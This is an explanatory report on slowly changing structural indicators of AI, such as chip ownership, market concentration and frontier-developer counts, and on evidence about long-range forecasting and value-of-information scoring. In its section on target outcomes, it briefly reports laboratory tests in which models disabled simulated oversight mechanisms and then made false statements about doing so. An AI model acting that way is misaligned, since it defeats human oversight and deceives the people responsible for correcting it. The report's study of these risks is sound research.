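# Slowly changing structural indicators for tracking the long-run trajectory of AI

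## What structural indicators are and what they are meant to predict

Structural indicators of artificial intelligence (AI) are measurable features of how people produce, own and govern AI, such as who owns the chips and where they come from, how many organisations can build the strongest models, and which laws apply. Capability measures are instead about what a given model can do. Analysts use structural indicators to think about decades because they hypothesise that many of them are slow variables, meaning quantities whose value, rank order or growth rate usually persists for years.

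Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft and put into effect. Structural indicators are appealing because anyone planning on that timescale needs facts that will still hold when the law takes effect.

A benchmark score, the result of a standardised test of AI systems, is a typical fast measure. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents reliably completed some coding tasks that take a programmer half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before, and newer models have since far exceeded that figure. A benchmark also stops being useful once models answer nearly every question correctly, because it no longer distinguishes between them. Researchers then write a harder test, and the data series breaks. Shares of chip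 ownership change more slowly. Epoch AI, a research group that studies the inputs to AI, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 63 percent of the world's AI computing power in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025. That increase is real but modest for nearly two years in this industry, and a percentage of the total will mean much the same thing in 2036.

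### Three terms

AI compute is the processing capacity of the chips used to train and run AI models. Because chips differ in power, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* measures compute in H100-equivalents instead of counting chips. A chip's H100-equivalent is its peak speed on low-precision operations divided by that of Nvidia's H100 chip. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit reflects rated speed, which can differ from speed on real workloads. The compute a company owns can also differ from the compute it uses, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies.

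A frontier developer is an organisation able to build models at or near the best current capability. The term has no natural boundary, so every count of frontier developers has to state its cut-off. Epoch AI tracks the compute use of five such developers. According to the compliance firm Secure Privacy, California's transparency law for frontier AI, SB 53, sets the cut-off at training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The firm estimates that this covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and "a handful of others".

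The developer of an open-weight model releases its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, so that anyone can download and run it. These models let organisations use a strong system even if they couldn't build one. A country might have two frontier developers and ten thousand organisations running the models those two released.

### Level, growth rate and share

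Whether a quantity counts as fast or slow depends on how an analyst expresses it. In a hypothetical market, for example, three firms, A, B and C, own all the chips.

| Year | Total chips | A | B | C | Growth over the year | Shares of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 30 | 20 | | 50%, 30%, 20% |
| 1 | 300 | 147 | 93 | 60 | 3.0-fold | 49%, 31%, 20% |
| 2 | 800 | 384 | 248 | 168 | 2.7-fold | 48%, 31%, 21% |

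Suppose that in year 1 a forecaster predicts year 2 by assuming that one quantity will stay the same. If they assume a constant level, they predict 300 chips, but the actual number is 800. If they assume a constant growth rate, they predict another tripling, to 900, which is about 12 percent too high. If they assume constant shares, they are off by one percentage point each for A and C, and if they assume a constant rank order, they are exactly right.

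A firm's share next year equals its share this year multiplied by its own growth and divided by the market's growth. Firm A grew 2.94-fold in the first year while the market grew 3-fold, so its share fell to 2.94/3, or 98%, of its previous value. Anything that lifts all firms alike, such as cheaper chips or a rush of investment, affects both growth figures equally and cancels out. Shares therefore change slowly when the main forces act on all firms at once, but not when luck or strategy favours one firm.

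Real figures partly follow the pattern. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* reports that Amazon's share of the cloud services market fell two percentage points in the year to mid-2026 while Google's rose two, and Amazon stayed first. Real growth rates are less dependable than those in the invented market. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since, so a forecaster who relied on the 2023 rate would soon have greatly overestimated growth.

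Rank order can also change quickly. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre by computing power has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and sites belonging to several different companies have held it. The record depends on who most recently finished a big building, so there is no factor common to all the companies that cancels out when they are ranked. Knowing who holds the record now is almost no help in predicting who will hold it in three years.

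### Measuring concentration

Several structural indicators concern how unevenly firms or countries divide something between them. The usual summary is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. With shares in percent,

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

and a monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. For the invented market in year 0, with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the sum is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. Squaring gives the large firms most of the weight: A has half the market and supplies about two thirds of the index.

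Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the effective number, which is the number of equal-sized participants that would produce the same index. Here it is 10,000 / 3,800, or about 2.6. By year 2 the market has grown eightfold, but the index has fallen only to 3,706 and the effective number has risen to 2.7. American competition authorities treat a market between 1,000 and 1,800 points as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated, according to the Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024). An HHI of 1,800 corresponds to about 5.6 equal-sized firms.

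The index depends heavily on what the analyst counts. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, finds an HHI of around 490 for the organisations that released frontier models in 2025, equivalent to about twenty equal developers under a generous cut-off. Grouping the same kind of data by country gives more than 5,000, equivalent to fewer than two equal countries. Akimitsu finds 8,100 for advanced packaging, the step in making AI chips that joins processor and memory, because a single firm does about 90 percent of the work. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the equivalent of only 540 for AI hardware as a whole, but it counts business relationships among 740 organisations and predicts that weighting by revenue would give a higher figure. It also finds that concentration rose while the number of organisations grew, so a head count and an effective number can move in opposite directions.

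The HHI does not reflect which firm holds which share. If A and C traded places, it would still be 3,800, though the change might matter a great deal if the two firms answered to different governments. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) adds that the index misses coalitions and participants' positions in a network. Three developers with equal shares score 3,333 whether they all rent from one cloud company or each have their own data centres. A high score also does not establish market power. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's caution that concentration can rise simply because efficient firms win customers.

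### The outcomes in question

Structural indicators are useful mainly for predicting target outcomes, which are later events or conditions that people care about. Four target outcomes recur in this report: whether governments can monitor or restrain AI development, whether competition between developers erodes safety work, whether power concentrates in few hands, and whether misaligned AI systems cause serious harm. These outcomes differ considerably in how much of them we can observe today.

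Outsiders can see that governments have arrangements to monitor AI, but can see much less of how they work. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements on 5 May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Frontier AI National Security Testing Agreements*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a June executive order that called for a classified process for assessing models' cyber capabilities. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, advocates were still asking the president to publish the voluntary review framework that supports the order.

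A government's power to restrain is harder to observe than its power to monitor, because it shows only when the government tries to stop something. On 29 September 2026, the chip designer Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The accord carries no penalties, so it is weak evidence either way about what the US government could enforce.

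The argument that competition discourages safety work is well developed, but the effect has been little measured. A firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival, as Bengio and colleagues note. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this argument. Each developer chooses how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Arriving early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one developer wipes out what all of them have at stake. Each developer therefore gains privately from speed while bearing only part of the danger it adds. In the model, three racing developers take 18 months to get from automated coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. They would take 69 months under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff. Adding developers makes each one race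 harder, provided that the danger for the industry as a whole does not rise simply because there are more of them. A link like this would make the number of developers worth tracking.

Gan's figures illustrate a mechanism rather than measure one. The 18 months come from a published scenario, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would spend half their compute on capability research. The model also assumes that 5 percent of compute goes to safety research, although an observer would want to track the real share. Outsiders can instead count published documents such as safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues found that twelve companies published or updated theirs in 2025, but warn that evidence on how well such practices work remains limited.

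Concentration of power is harder to observe than the existing estimates of chip ownership and market shares suggest. If "power" just means owning compute, then predicting it from compute ownership is circular. The outcome has to be something separate that comes later, such as a few companies or states making decisions that nobody else can contest, and there is no agreed measure of that.

Bengio and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions. Researchers have seen precursors in laboratory tests, where models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. The most serious form, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, has not happened, so there is no historical record for testing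 whether a structural indicator predicts it. Any claimed link has to rest on models, analogies with other technologies, or less serious incidents.

### Persistence and news

The more slowly an indicator changes, the less a new reading adds to what forecasters already know. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so that market has a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of 10,000, the maximum, and someone who knew last year's value learns nothing from this year's. By contrast, the owner of the largest data centre changes so often that each reading is informative but out of date within months. A good long-run indicator has to be persistent enough to project, but its changes must be frequent or informative enough to alter someone's forecast. Numerical tests can settle whether a variable changes slowly. Its value of information, the amount by which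 learning it should reduce uncertainty about an outcome, has to be assessed separately.

The trade-off is less severe if we separate an indicator's level from changes in it. The level describes the situation people have to act in. As long as ASML has no rival, a government with influence over that company has influence over every new plant for the most advanced chips, which is useful to know even in a year when nothing changes. A change is evidence that something has begun to alter that situation, and its size is not a reliable guide to its importance. If a second maker took a tenth of the market, the HHI would fall only to 8,200, still far above the threshold for high concentration, but halting the supply would require the cooperation of two companies, perhaps in two countries.

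Gallium, a metal used in chips, shows how differently an indicator's level and changes in that level can perform as predictors. Akimitsu puts the HHI of gallium production by country at 9,401 in 2020 and 9,804 in 2025, with China making nearly all of it throughout. During that period, China began requiring licences for gallium exports and then banned exports to the United States. The index was already high enough in 2020 to show China's leverage, but its small rise gave almost no warning that China was about to use it.

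Changes are also harder to measure accurately. Epoch AI's middle estimate for December 2025 is that OpenAI had the use of 1.74 million H100-equivalents and Google DeepMind 1.58 million. But DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.5 million, largely because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and its other businesses. If the next estimate puts DeepMind first, the reason could be that DeepMind overtook OpenAI or that Epoch AI got better information about Google.

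## How slow a variable must be, and how well slow variables have been forecast

Testing whether a variable is slow requires a numerical definition. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) used one to select variables that people had some hope of forecasting 25 years ahead. A variable counted as slow if its base rate of change, meaning the share of cases in which a change occurs, was between 5 and 25 percent over 25 years. The upper limit excludes things that change too often for a long-range forecast to be worth making, and the lower limit excludes things so stable that forecasting them takes no skill, such as whether Iceland will build a nuclear weapon.

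### Yearly chances and 25-year chances

Most records in AI cover only a few years, so it helps to restate this band as a yearly chance. Suppose a variable has the same chance f of changing every year, regardless of what happened before. Its chance of going T years without a change is 1 − f multiplied by itself T times, so the chance P of at least one change is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

If T is 25 years, a 5 percent chance over the whole period is about 0.2 percent a year, and a 25 percent chance is about 1.1 percent a year.

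| Chance of change each year | Chance of no change in 10 years | Chance of at least one change in 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98% | 5% |
| 1.1% | 90% | 24% |
| 3% | 74% | 53% |
| 10% | 35% | 93% |

A yearly chance of 3 percent becomes 53 percent over 25 years, far outside the band. People relying on intuition can overestimate or underestimate such cumulative chances. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a 1 percent chance of nuclear war each year. The chance of war within a century is then 63 percent, but adding the yearly chances gives 100 percent and averaging them gives 1 percent.

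The band suits yes-or-no events, such as whether a border moves. A market share moves a little every quarter, so an analyst has to decide what counts as a change, perhaps the leading firm losing first place or its share moving by more than ten percentage points. That choice partly determines whether the share counts as slow, since the same share could be fast with a threshold of one point and slow with a threshold of twenty.

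### Half-life

For a quantity that fluctuates around a usual level, the half-life is a more natural measure of slowness. In the simplest model, a fraction φ (the Greek letter phi) of this year's deviation from the usual level remains next year, and new disturbances come on top. After k years the remaining fraction is φ^k. Half the deviation has gone when φ^k equals 0.5, which gives

half-life = ln(0.5) / ln(φ)

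where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose a firm's usual market share is 30 percent and an unusually good year lifts it to 40. If φ is 0.95, the half-life is 13.5 years, and without new disturbances the firm would still have 36 percent a decade later. If φ is 0.7, the half-life is 1.9 years, and within a decade the share would be almost exactly 30 percent again. A forecaster looking ten years ahead should therefore give this year's share a lot of weight when φ is 0.95 and almost none when it is 0.7.

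Estimating φ takes far more data than exists for AI. An analyst compares each year's value with the previous year's, so even a ten-year series, longer than most in AI, allows only nine comparisons. Estimates from such short series are also too low on average, because the analyst doesn't know the variable's true usual level and has to use the ten-year average instead. A series with a half-life of 13.5 years may stay above its usual level for the whole decade, but it will still cross its ten-year average, and those crossings look like quick returns to the usual level.

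A standard approximation puts the average underestimate of φ at (1 + 3φ)/n, where n is the number of readings, though it is rough for very short series. With ten yearly readings, estimates average about 0.57 when the true φ is 0.95, and about 0.39 when it is 0.7. Individual estimates typically miss those averages by roughly 0.3, so an estimate of 0.5 is compatible with a half-life of two years or of thirteen. More frequent readings barely help, because ten years is less than one half-life when φ is 0.95. By the same approximation, forty quarterly readings from that decade give an average estimate equivalent to a yearly φ of about 0.6.

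Structural breaks, which are lasting changes in a variable's level, trend or behaviour, cause a different error. Suppose a firm's share is 20 percent for five years, jumps to 40 when a rival leaves the market, and stays there for another five. The average is 30, so the deviations are −10 in each of the first five years and +10 in each of the next five. A common way to estimate φ is to multiply each deviation by the next, add up the products and divide by the sum of the squared deviations, which here gives 700/1,000, or 0.7. An analyst using this estimate would conclude that half of any deviation disappears within two years and would forecast a fall from 40 towards 30. But the share has never been 30, and nothing in this market pulls it towards that level.

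A single short record cannot establish that a variable is slow, even if it contains no breaks. A variable with a 3 percent yearly chance of breaking lasts ten years without a break 74 percent of the time, and one with a 0.2 percent yearly chance does so 98 percent of the time. Ten unbroken years are therefore only about 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate. At the conventional 95 percent confidence level, they do not rule out even a 25 percent yearly chance, so researchers usually pool many similar cases, such as the borders of dozens of countries.

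### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

There is little good evidence on how well people forecast slow variables. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that later helped to fund the Tetlock study, searched for past forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that it could learn little from them. Few forecasters stated probabilities, and many used words too vague to check. A 1964 forecast expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but did not define "reliable". Even precise forecasts could be hard to score. One from 1967 gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but one of the two sources available for checking it counted only people aged 15 and over.

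Tetlock had collected numerical forecasts on precise questions decades earlier, from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both sets of forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or other groups would declare itself a nuclear power, with a test explosion as evidence, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 forecasters also answered 40 questions about whether borders would move or regions would break away. The researchers left out implausible cases and asked about places such as Pakistan, Iran and Japan for nuclear weapons and Sudan, Ukraine and Canada for borders. Based on their own accounts of their careers and publications, 4 of the 1988 forecasters and 11 of the 1997 forecasters counted as experts on nuclear proliferation, and 9 of the 1997 forecasters counted as experts on borders.

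By 2022 all the 25-year forecasts had come due. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea each counted twice because both groups had judged them, so there were five changes in 42 questions, a base rate of 12 percent. Borders changed in 9 of 40 cases, or 23 percent. Spread over 25 years, these rates are roughly 0.5 and 1 percent a year, both inside the band.

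Tetlock and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, if it happens and 0.81 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

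That standard is easy to beat when events are rare, so they added two simple rules for comparison. One always predicted no change, and the other always gave the base rate for the period. The base-rate rule had an unfair advantage because it used frequencies that nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997.

| Average Brier score | Predict no change | Predict the base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
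| Proliferation, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Proliferation, all periods | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.057 | 0.034 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Borders, all periods | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.092 | 0.097 |

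On proliferation, experts scored 0.034 and non-experts 0.057. The experts only matched the simple rules at five years, when almost nothing had happened, but beat them at 10 and 25 years. On borders, experts scored 0.097 and non-experts 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance. Error grew by about 0.005 a year on borders and 0.002 on proliferation.

The proliferation experts did better than non-experts mainly at distinguishing countries that would become nuclear powers from those that would not. In their 25-year forecasts, experts gave the first group an average chance of 72 percent and the second 9 percent, while non-experts gave 52 and 13 percent. The experts were not simply more alarmed. Across all periods, when they put the chance above 50 percent, the event failed to happen 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for non-experts. On both topics, the average of several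 people's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's forecast, and averaging helped most at 25 years.

The border results also show how the compounding formula can fail. Four of the 40 cases changed within five years. If that rate had continued, 41 percent would have changed within 25 years, but only 23 percent did. A likely reason is that the least stable borders changed first, so the remaining ones were more stable. A yearly chance estimated from a turbulent period, or from cases that differ in stability, can therefore overstate long-run change.

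### Weaknesses and replies

The study has serious weaknesses, many of which Tetlock and colleagues list. The samples were small, and the test of expertise was crude. Participants spent about a minute on each country. The probability scale rose in steps of ten percentage points, so someone who thought a chance was 3 percent had to answer zero. Zeros made up 65 percent of all answers. The researchers also chose slow variables to give forecasters what they call a sporting chance. The results cannot show how well people forecast political events in general.

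The evidence for the experts' advantage is also weaker than it looks, because the 126 scores in the main comparison come from 42 questions at three overlapping horizons, and only three countries changed status. Anyone who singled out India, Pakistan and North Korea would have looked skilled on all five positive cases. The base rate also depends on which countries the researchers chose. If they had asked about all 200 or so states in both years, the same five changes would have given a rate of about 1 percent, which is too low to fit their definition of a slow variable.

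They rescored the forecasts against invented histories to see how much the result depended on luck. If Iran had become a nuclear power, the experts' lead would have grown slightly. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had followed, the lead would have shrunk but not disappeared.

Three political scientists published comments on the study, largely about why expertise helped with only one of the two topics. Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, suggests that nuclear programmes are so technical that a well-informed newspaper reader will overestimate how easy it is to build a bomb, while border disputes demand less specialist knowledge. Treisman (2024), in *What is predictable*, attributes the difference to what he calls causal regularity. Building a bomb requires much the same things everywhere, but borders change for various local reasons. On his account, expertise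 helps most when the causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone already knows them.

Solingen (2024), in *Nuclear cascades or more of the same*, proposes that non-experts relied on a simple theory that threatened states build nuclear weapons if they can. In their reply, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues find some support for this. Non-experts gave Saudi Arabia an average chance of 14 percent and Japan 10 percent, while experts gave them 6 and 5 percent. Iran does not fit the pattern, because experts gave it a higher chance than non-experts did, 52 percent compared with 46. By 2022 it had not declared itself a nuclear power.

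The reply also reports how well people ranked the cases, measured by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a forecaster gave a higher chance of change to a randomly chosen case that changed than to a randomly chosen case that did not. Guessing gives 0.5. Between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts, the AUC on proliferation fell from 0.98 to 0.97 for experts and from 0.93 to 0.89 for non-experts. On borders, it fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

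Tetlock and colleagues accept that scores this high partly reflect easy questions. If every proliferation question had been as hard as the one about Iran, they write, expertise would have been worth almost nothing. They propose a new tournament for 2024 to 2049, in which researchers could test whether a short checklist makes newcomers as accurate as specialists. The checklist might ask whether a country can build a weapon and whether its leaders think the benefits outweigh the sanctions. Until someone runs such a test, the study is best taken as proof that skillful forecasting 25 years ahead is possible in at least one field.

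### Whether slow variables predict other things

Tetlock's participants forecast whether slow variables would change. A structural indicator also has to help predict a separate target outcome. Some of the most detailed evidence on this kind of prediction concerns political instability. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) tried to predict civil wars, collapses of democracy and similar crises two years ahead, for a CIA-funded task force.

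For each of 117 crises between 1955 and 2003, researchers randomly picked three countries in the same region that stayed stable, then compared all four countries as they had been two years before the crisis. A statistical model gave each country a risk score, and the researchers set the alarm threshold so that the model missed crises and raised false alarms at about the same rate. The model classified slightly more than 80 percent of cases correctly. With data from four years before the crisis, accuracy fell only to 75 percent.

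Four variables were enough to forecast political instability: the type of political regime, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against a minority. Regime type mattered most. The model gave the highest risk to partial democracies in which rival blocs treat politics as winner-take-all. Their odds of instability were more than 30 times those of full autocracies. Regime type and infant mortality usually persist for years, so this is evidence that slow variables can help forecast sudden events.

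Goldstone and colleagues had expected to need a much more complicated model. They tried neural networks and many other variables, and discarded several variables that were statistically significant but did not improve accuracy. They also point out that some conditions change too little to help near-term forecasts. Mountainous terrain, a standard variable in research on civil war, may make a country more prone to conflict, but it is the same in the year before a war as in any peaceful year.

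A stricter test simulated an analyst who ranked the world's countries by risk each year from 1995 to 2004, using only earlier data to set the model's weights. Of the 21 crises in that period, 18 occurred in countries ranked in the riskiest fifth. But that fifth also included 233 cases in which a country stayed stable, so 93 percent of the high-risk rankings were false alarms.

Some of those alarms may only have been early. The riskiest tenth contained 14 crises in about 125 country-years (one country observed for one year), or 11 percent a year. For a country that stayed in that tenth, the compounding formula gives a 45 percent chance of crisis within five years and 70 percent within ten. Goldstone and colleagues followed countries after they entered the riskiest tenth and estimated similar chances, almost half within five years and nearly 70 percent within ten. So an indicator that is almost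 useless for predicting next year's crisis can still be informative about the next decade.

The test was less independent than it appears, because the researchers had already used data up to 2003 to choose their four variables. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) reassessed the model and found that its predictive power peaked in 1995–2004, the same decade as the original test, and that it performed relatively poorly in later years. The model treats autocracies as fairly safe, so the Arab uprisings reduced its accuracy, but they explain only part of the decline. The paper found similar problems with models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time. A variable can therefore keep changing slowly while its connection to the outcome weakens.

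Many claimed predictors are never tested on new data. Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010), in *The perils of policy by p-value*, observe that research on conflict had produced many statistically significant results but little accurate guidance about where conflict would begin. A condition can be a statistically significant predictor and still forecast poorly. Suppose a condition doubles a country's yearly chance of civil war from 1 to 2 percent, and half of 7,500 country-years have it. About 75 wars would start with the condition and 38 without it. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand times, so the result would be highly significant. Yet no war would start in 98 percent of the country-years with the condition, and a third of the wars would start in country-years without it.

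Ward and colleagues therefore want researchers to test models routinely on data that was not used to build them. This also guards against overfitting, in which a model matches chance patterns in past data that will not recur. Models can pass such tests, at least over short periods. *Toward a new generation of conflict prediction* (Ward 2013) describes one that forecasts conflict month by month up to six months ahead and is about as accurate on new data as on data from the previous ten years. Nobody has an equivalent result for forecasts 25 years ahead, because few models are old enough.

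### Applying the evidence to AI

The proliferation result applies best to parts of AI where, as in proliferation, few organisations take part, the physical requirements are hard to meet, and specialists watch closely. The manufacture of advanced chips is one example. AI law looks more like the border questions, since a law can pass or fail for many local reasons, and experts may do no better than well-informed outsiders on such questions. These are analogies, and no AI forecast is old enough to test them over 25 years.

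Base rates are harder to apply to AI. Tetlock and colleagues could count changes across dozens of countries that faced a similar choice, but there is only one AI industry and its history is short. An analyst who wants to know how often the largest owner of computing power loses first place has to look at other industries, and cloud computing, railways and oil would probably give quite different rates. It is also riskier to assume that the chance of change stays constant from year to year. The basic requirements for building a nuclear weapon changed little between 1988 and 2022, whereas a new way of training AI models could change how many organisations can afford to train them.

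Forecasts of the worst target outcomes are also hard to judge, because those outcomes have never happened. Tetlock asked the 1997 participants about the chance of nuclear war within 25 years. The proliferation experts gave an average of 11 percent and everyone else 18 percent. No war occurred, so the experts scored better. If one had broken out in the first ten years, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for everyone else. As long as a catastrophe has not happened, whoever gave it the lowest probability has the best record, which is a poor reason to trust them about the loss of control over AI.

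Tetlock and colleagues recommend using the logarithmic score instead for such cases. If an event happens, the penalty is −ln(f), where f is the probability the forecaster gave it. Someone who gave 1 percent to a catastrophe that then occurred would score 4.6, twice the 2.3 of someone who gave 10 percent. Their Brier scores would be 0.98 and 0.81, which hardly distinguishes between them. Forecasters also need to be able to give probabilities between 0 and 10 percent, which Tetlock's scale did not allow. On that scale, a forecaster who thought the yearly chance was 0.2 percent and one who thought it was zero would both have answered zero for a 25-year period.

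Poast adds that useful forecasts are usually conditional. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to large-scale war, on the assumption that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, so strictly the forecast can't be scored, though Poast counts it as quite accurate. Forecasts about AI often depend on similar assumptions. For example, someone may expect governments to lose the ability to restrain AI developers only if advanced chip production spreads to more countries. An interviewer could ask that person how likely this loss is if production spreads and how likely it is if production doesn't. The difference between the two probabilities would measure how much the person thinks the supply chain matters.

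## How to measure what an indicator says about an outcome

The difference between two conditional probabilities leaves out how likely the condition is. Someone might believe that the spread of advanced chip production would double the risk of losing control of AI but almost certainly won't happen. That person should expect to learn little about the risk from watching the supply chain. Value of information (VOI) accounts for both judgments by measuring the expected reduction in uncertainty about the outcome.

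This section explains the version of value of information (VOI) used in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute. Economists usually define VOI as the expected gain from making a better decision, but *Conditional Trees* leaves decisions out and measures only uncertainty.

### Calculating the score

Let U be a yes-or-no outcome, such as a catastrophe by 2100, and let c be a yes-or-no indicator, such as whether ASML has a rival by 2035. If an event has probability p, its entropy is

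H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. It is zero when the event is certain or impossible and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 50 percent. The value of information is the entropy of U today minus the average entropy that will remain once the forecaster knows whether c happened:

VOI = H(P(U)) − [P(c) × H(P(U|c)) + P(not c) × H(P(U|not c))]

Here P(U|c) is the probability of U if c happens, and P(U|not c) is the probability of U if it does not.

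Take a forecaster who gives U a 10 percent chance and c a 30 percent chance, and who would raise the forecast for U to 20 percent if c happened. These three numbers determine the fourth, because the two possible future forecasts have to average out to today's 10 percent:

P(U|not c) = (0.10 − 0.30 × 0.20) / 0.70 = 5.7%

The entropy of U is 0.469 bits today. It would be 0.722 bits if c happened and 0.316 if it did not, so the average is 0.30 × 0.722 + 0.70 × 0.316, or 0.438 bits. The VOI is 0.469 − 0.438, or about 0.031 bits.

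A reduction of 0.031 bits is hard to interpret alone. An oracle that revealed whether U happens would remove all 0.469 bits of uncertainty, which is the most any indicator could remove. Dividing 0.031 by 0.469 gives 6.7 percent, which McCaslin and colleagues call the percentage of maximum VOI.

A single answer can leave the forecaster less certain than before. If c happens, the forecast moves from 10 percent towards 50 and entropy rises, although the average entropy over both answers can never rise. An appendix to *Conditional Trees* is therefore wrong to equate the fall in entropy after one answer with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new forecast is from the old one. The two quantities differ for each answer but have the same average, so the error does not affect the study's scores.

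### Rare changes and short windows

If the forecaster gives c only a 2 percent chance and keeps the other two numbers the same, the score falls from 6.7 percent of the maximum to 0.3 percent. The table compares these two cases with two others. Its fifth column shows the share of the total risk that comes from cases where c is true, which is P(c) × P(U\|c) divided by P(U).

| Chance of U | Chance of c | Chance of U if c happens | Chance of U if not | Share of the risk that passes through c | Percentage of maximum VOI |
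|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 20% | 5.7% | 60% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 2% | 20% | 9.8% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 2% | 50% | 9.2% | 10% | 3.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% | 0.05% | 50% | 25% |

The first two rows could describe the same slow variable. With a 1.4 percent chance of changing each year, it has a 30 percent chance of changing within 25 years but only a 2 percent chance within eighteen months. Over the short window, the forecaster will almost certainly learn that nothing has changed, which lowers the forecast for U only from 10 to 9.8 percent. In the third row, a change would multiply the risk by five, but the indicator still scores half as much as in the first row. A forecaster therefore learns little from a slow variable over a short window, even when a change in it would matter greatly. An analyst who reviewed indicators every year and dropped the lowest scorers would tend to drop the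 slow ones, including some that would be useful over decades.

The fourth row is an exception. This forecaster thinks c is very unlikely, but half of the total risk comes from cases where it occurs. The forecast would therefore halve if c didn't occur and rise a hundredfold if it did. A rare change can score highly if the outcome seldom happens without it. Few structural indicators are likely to meet this condition. For example, a catastrophe could probably happen whether two countries make chips or five.

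An indicator that doesn't change can also be informative if its current value isn't widely known. For example, the share of compute that developers use for safety research might stay constant for years, but outsiders cannot see it. Publishing it for the first time could have a high value of information (VOI), though repeating the same figure a year later would add almost none.

### The conditional trees study

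The institute's study, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023, was an early test of whether this measure can identify good questions about AI. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts, mostly on AI risk, and three superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent records on short-range forecasts, for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. They then named events that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening and would greatly change that estimate, usually one each for around 2030, 2050 and 2070. These events form a conditional tree, a diagram that shows how each event changes the probability of what comes after it.

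Staff turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 forecasting questions. Eight forecasters spent about a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes on each shortlisted one. Seven were official superforecasters and the eighth had a comparable record. The study reports detailed scores for 13 questions from the interviews and 10 popular AI questions from the public forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

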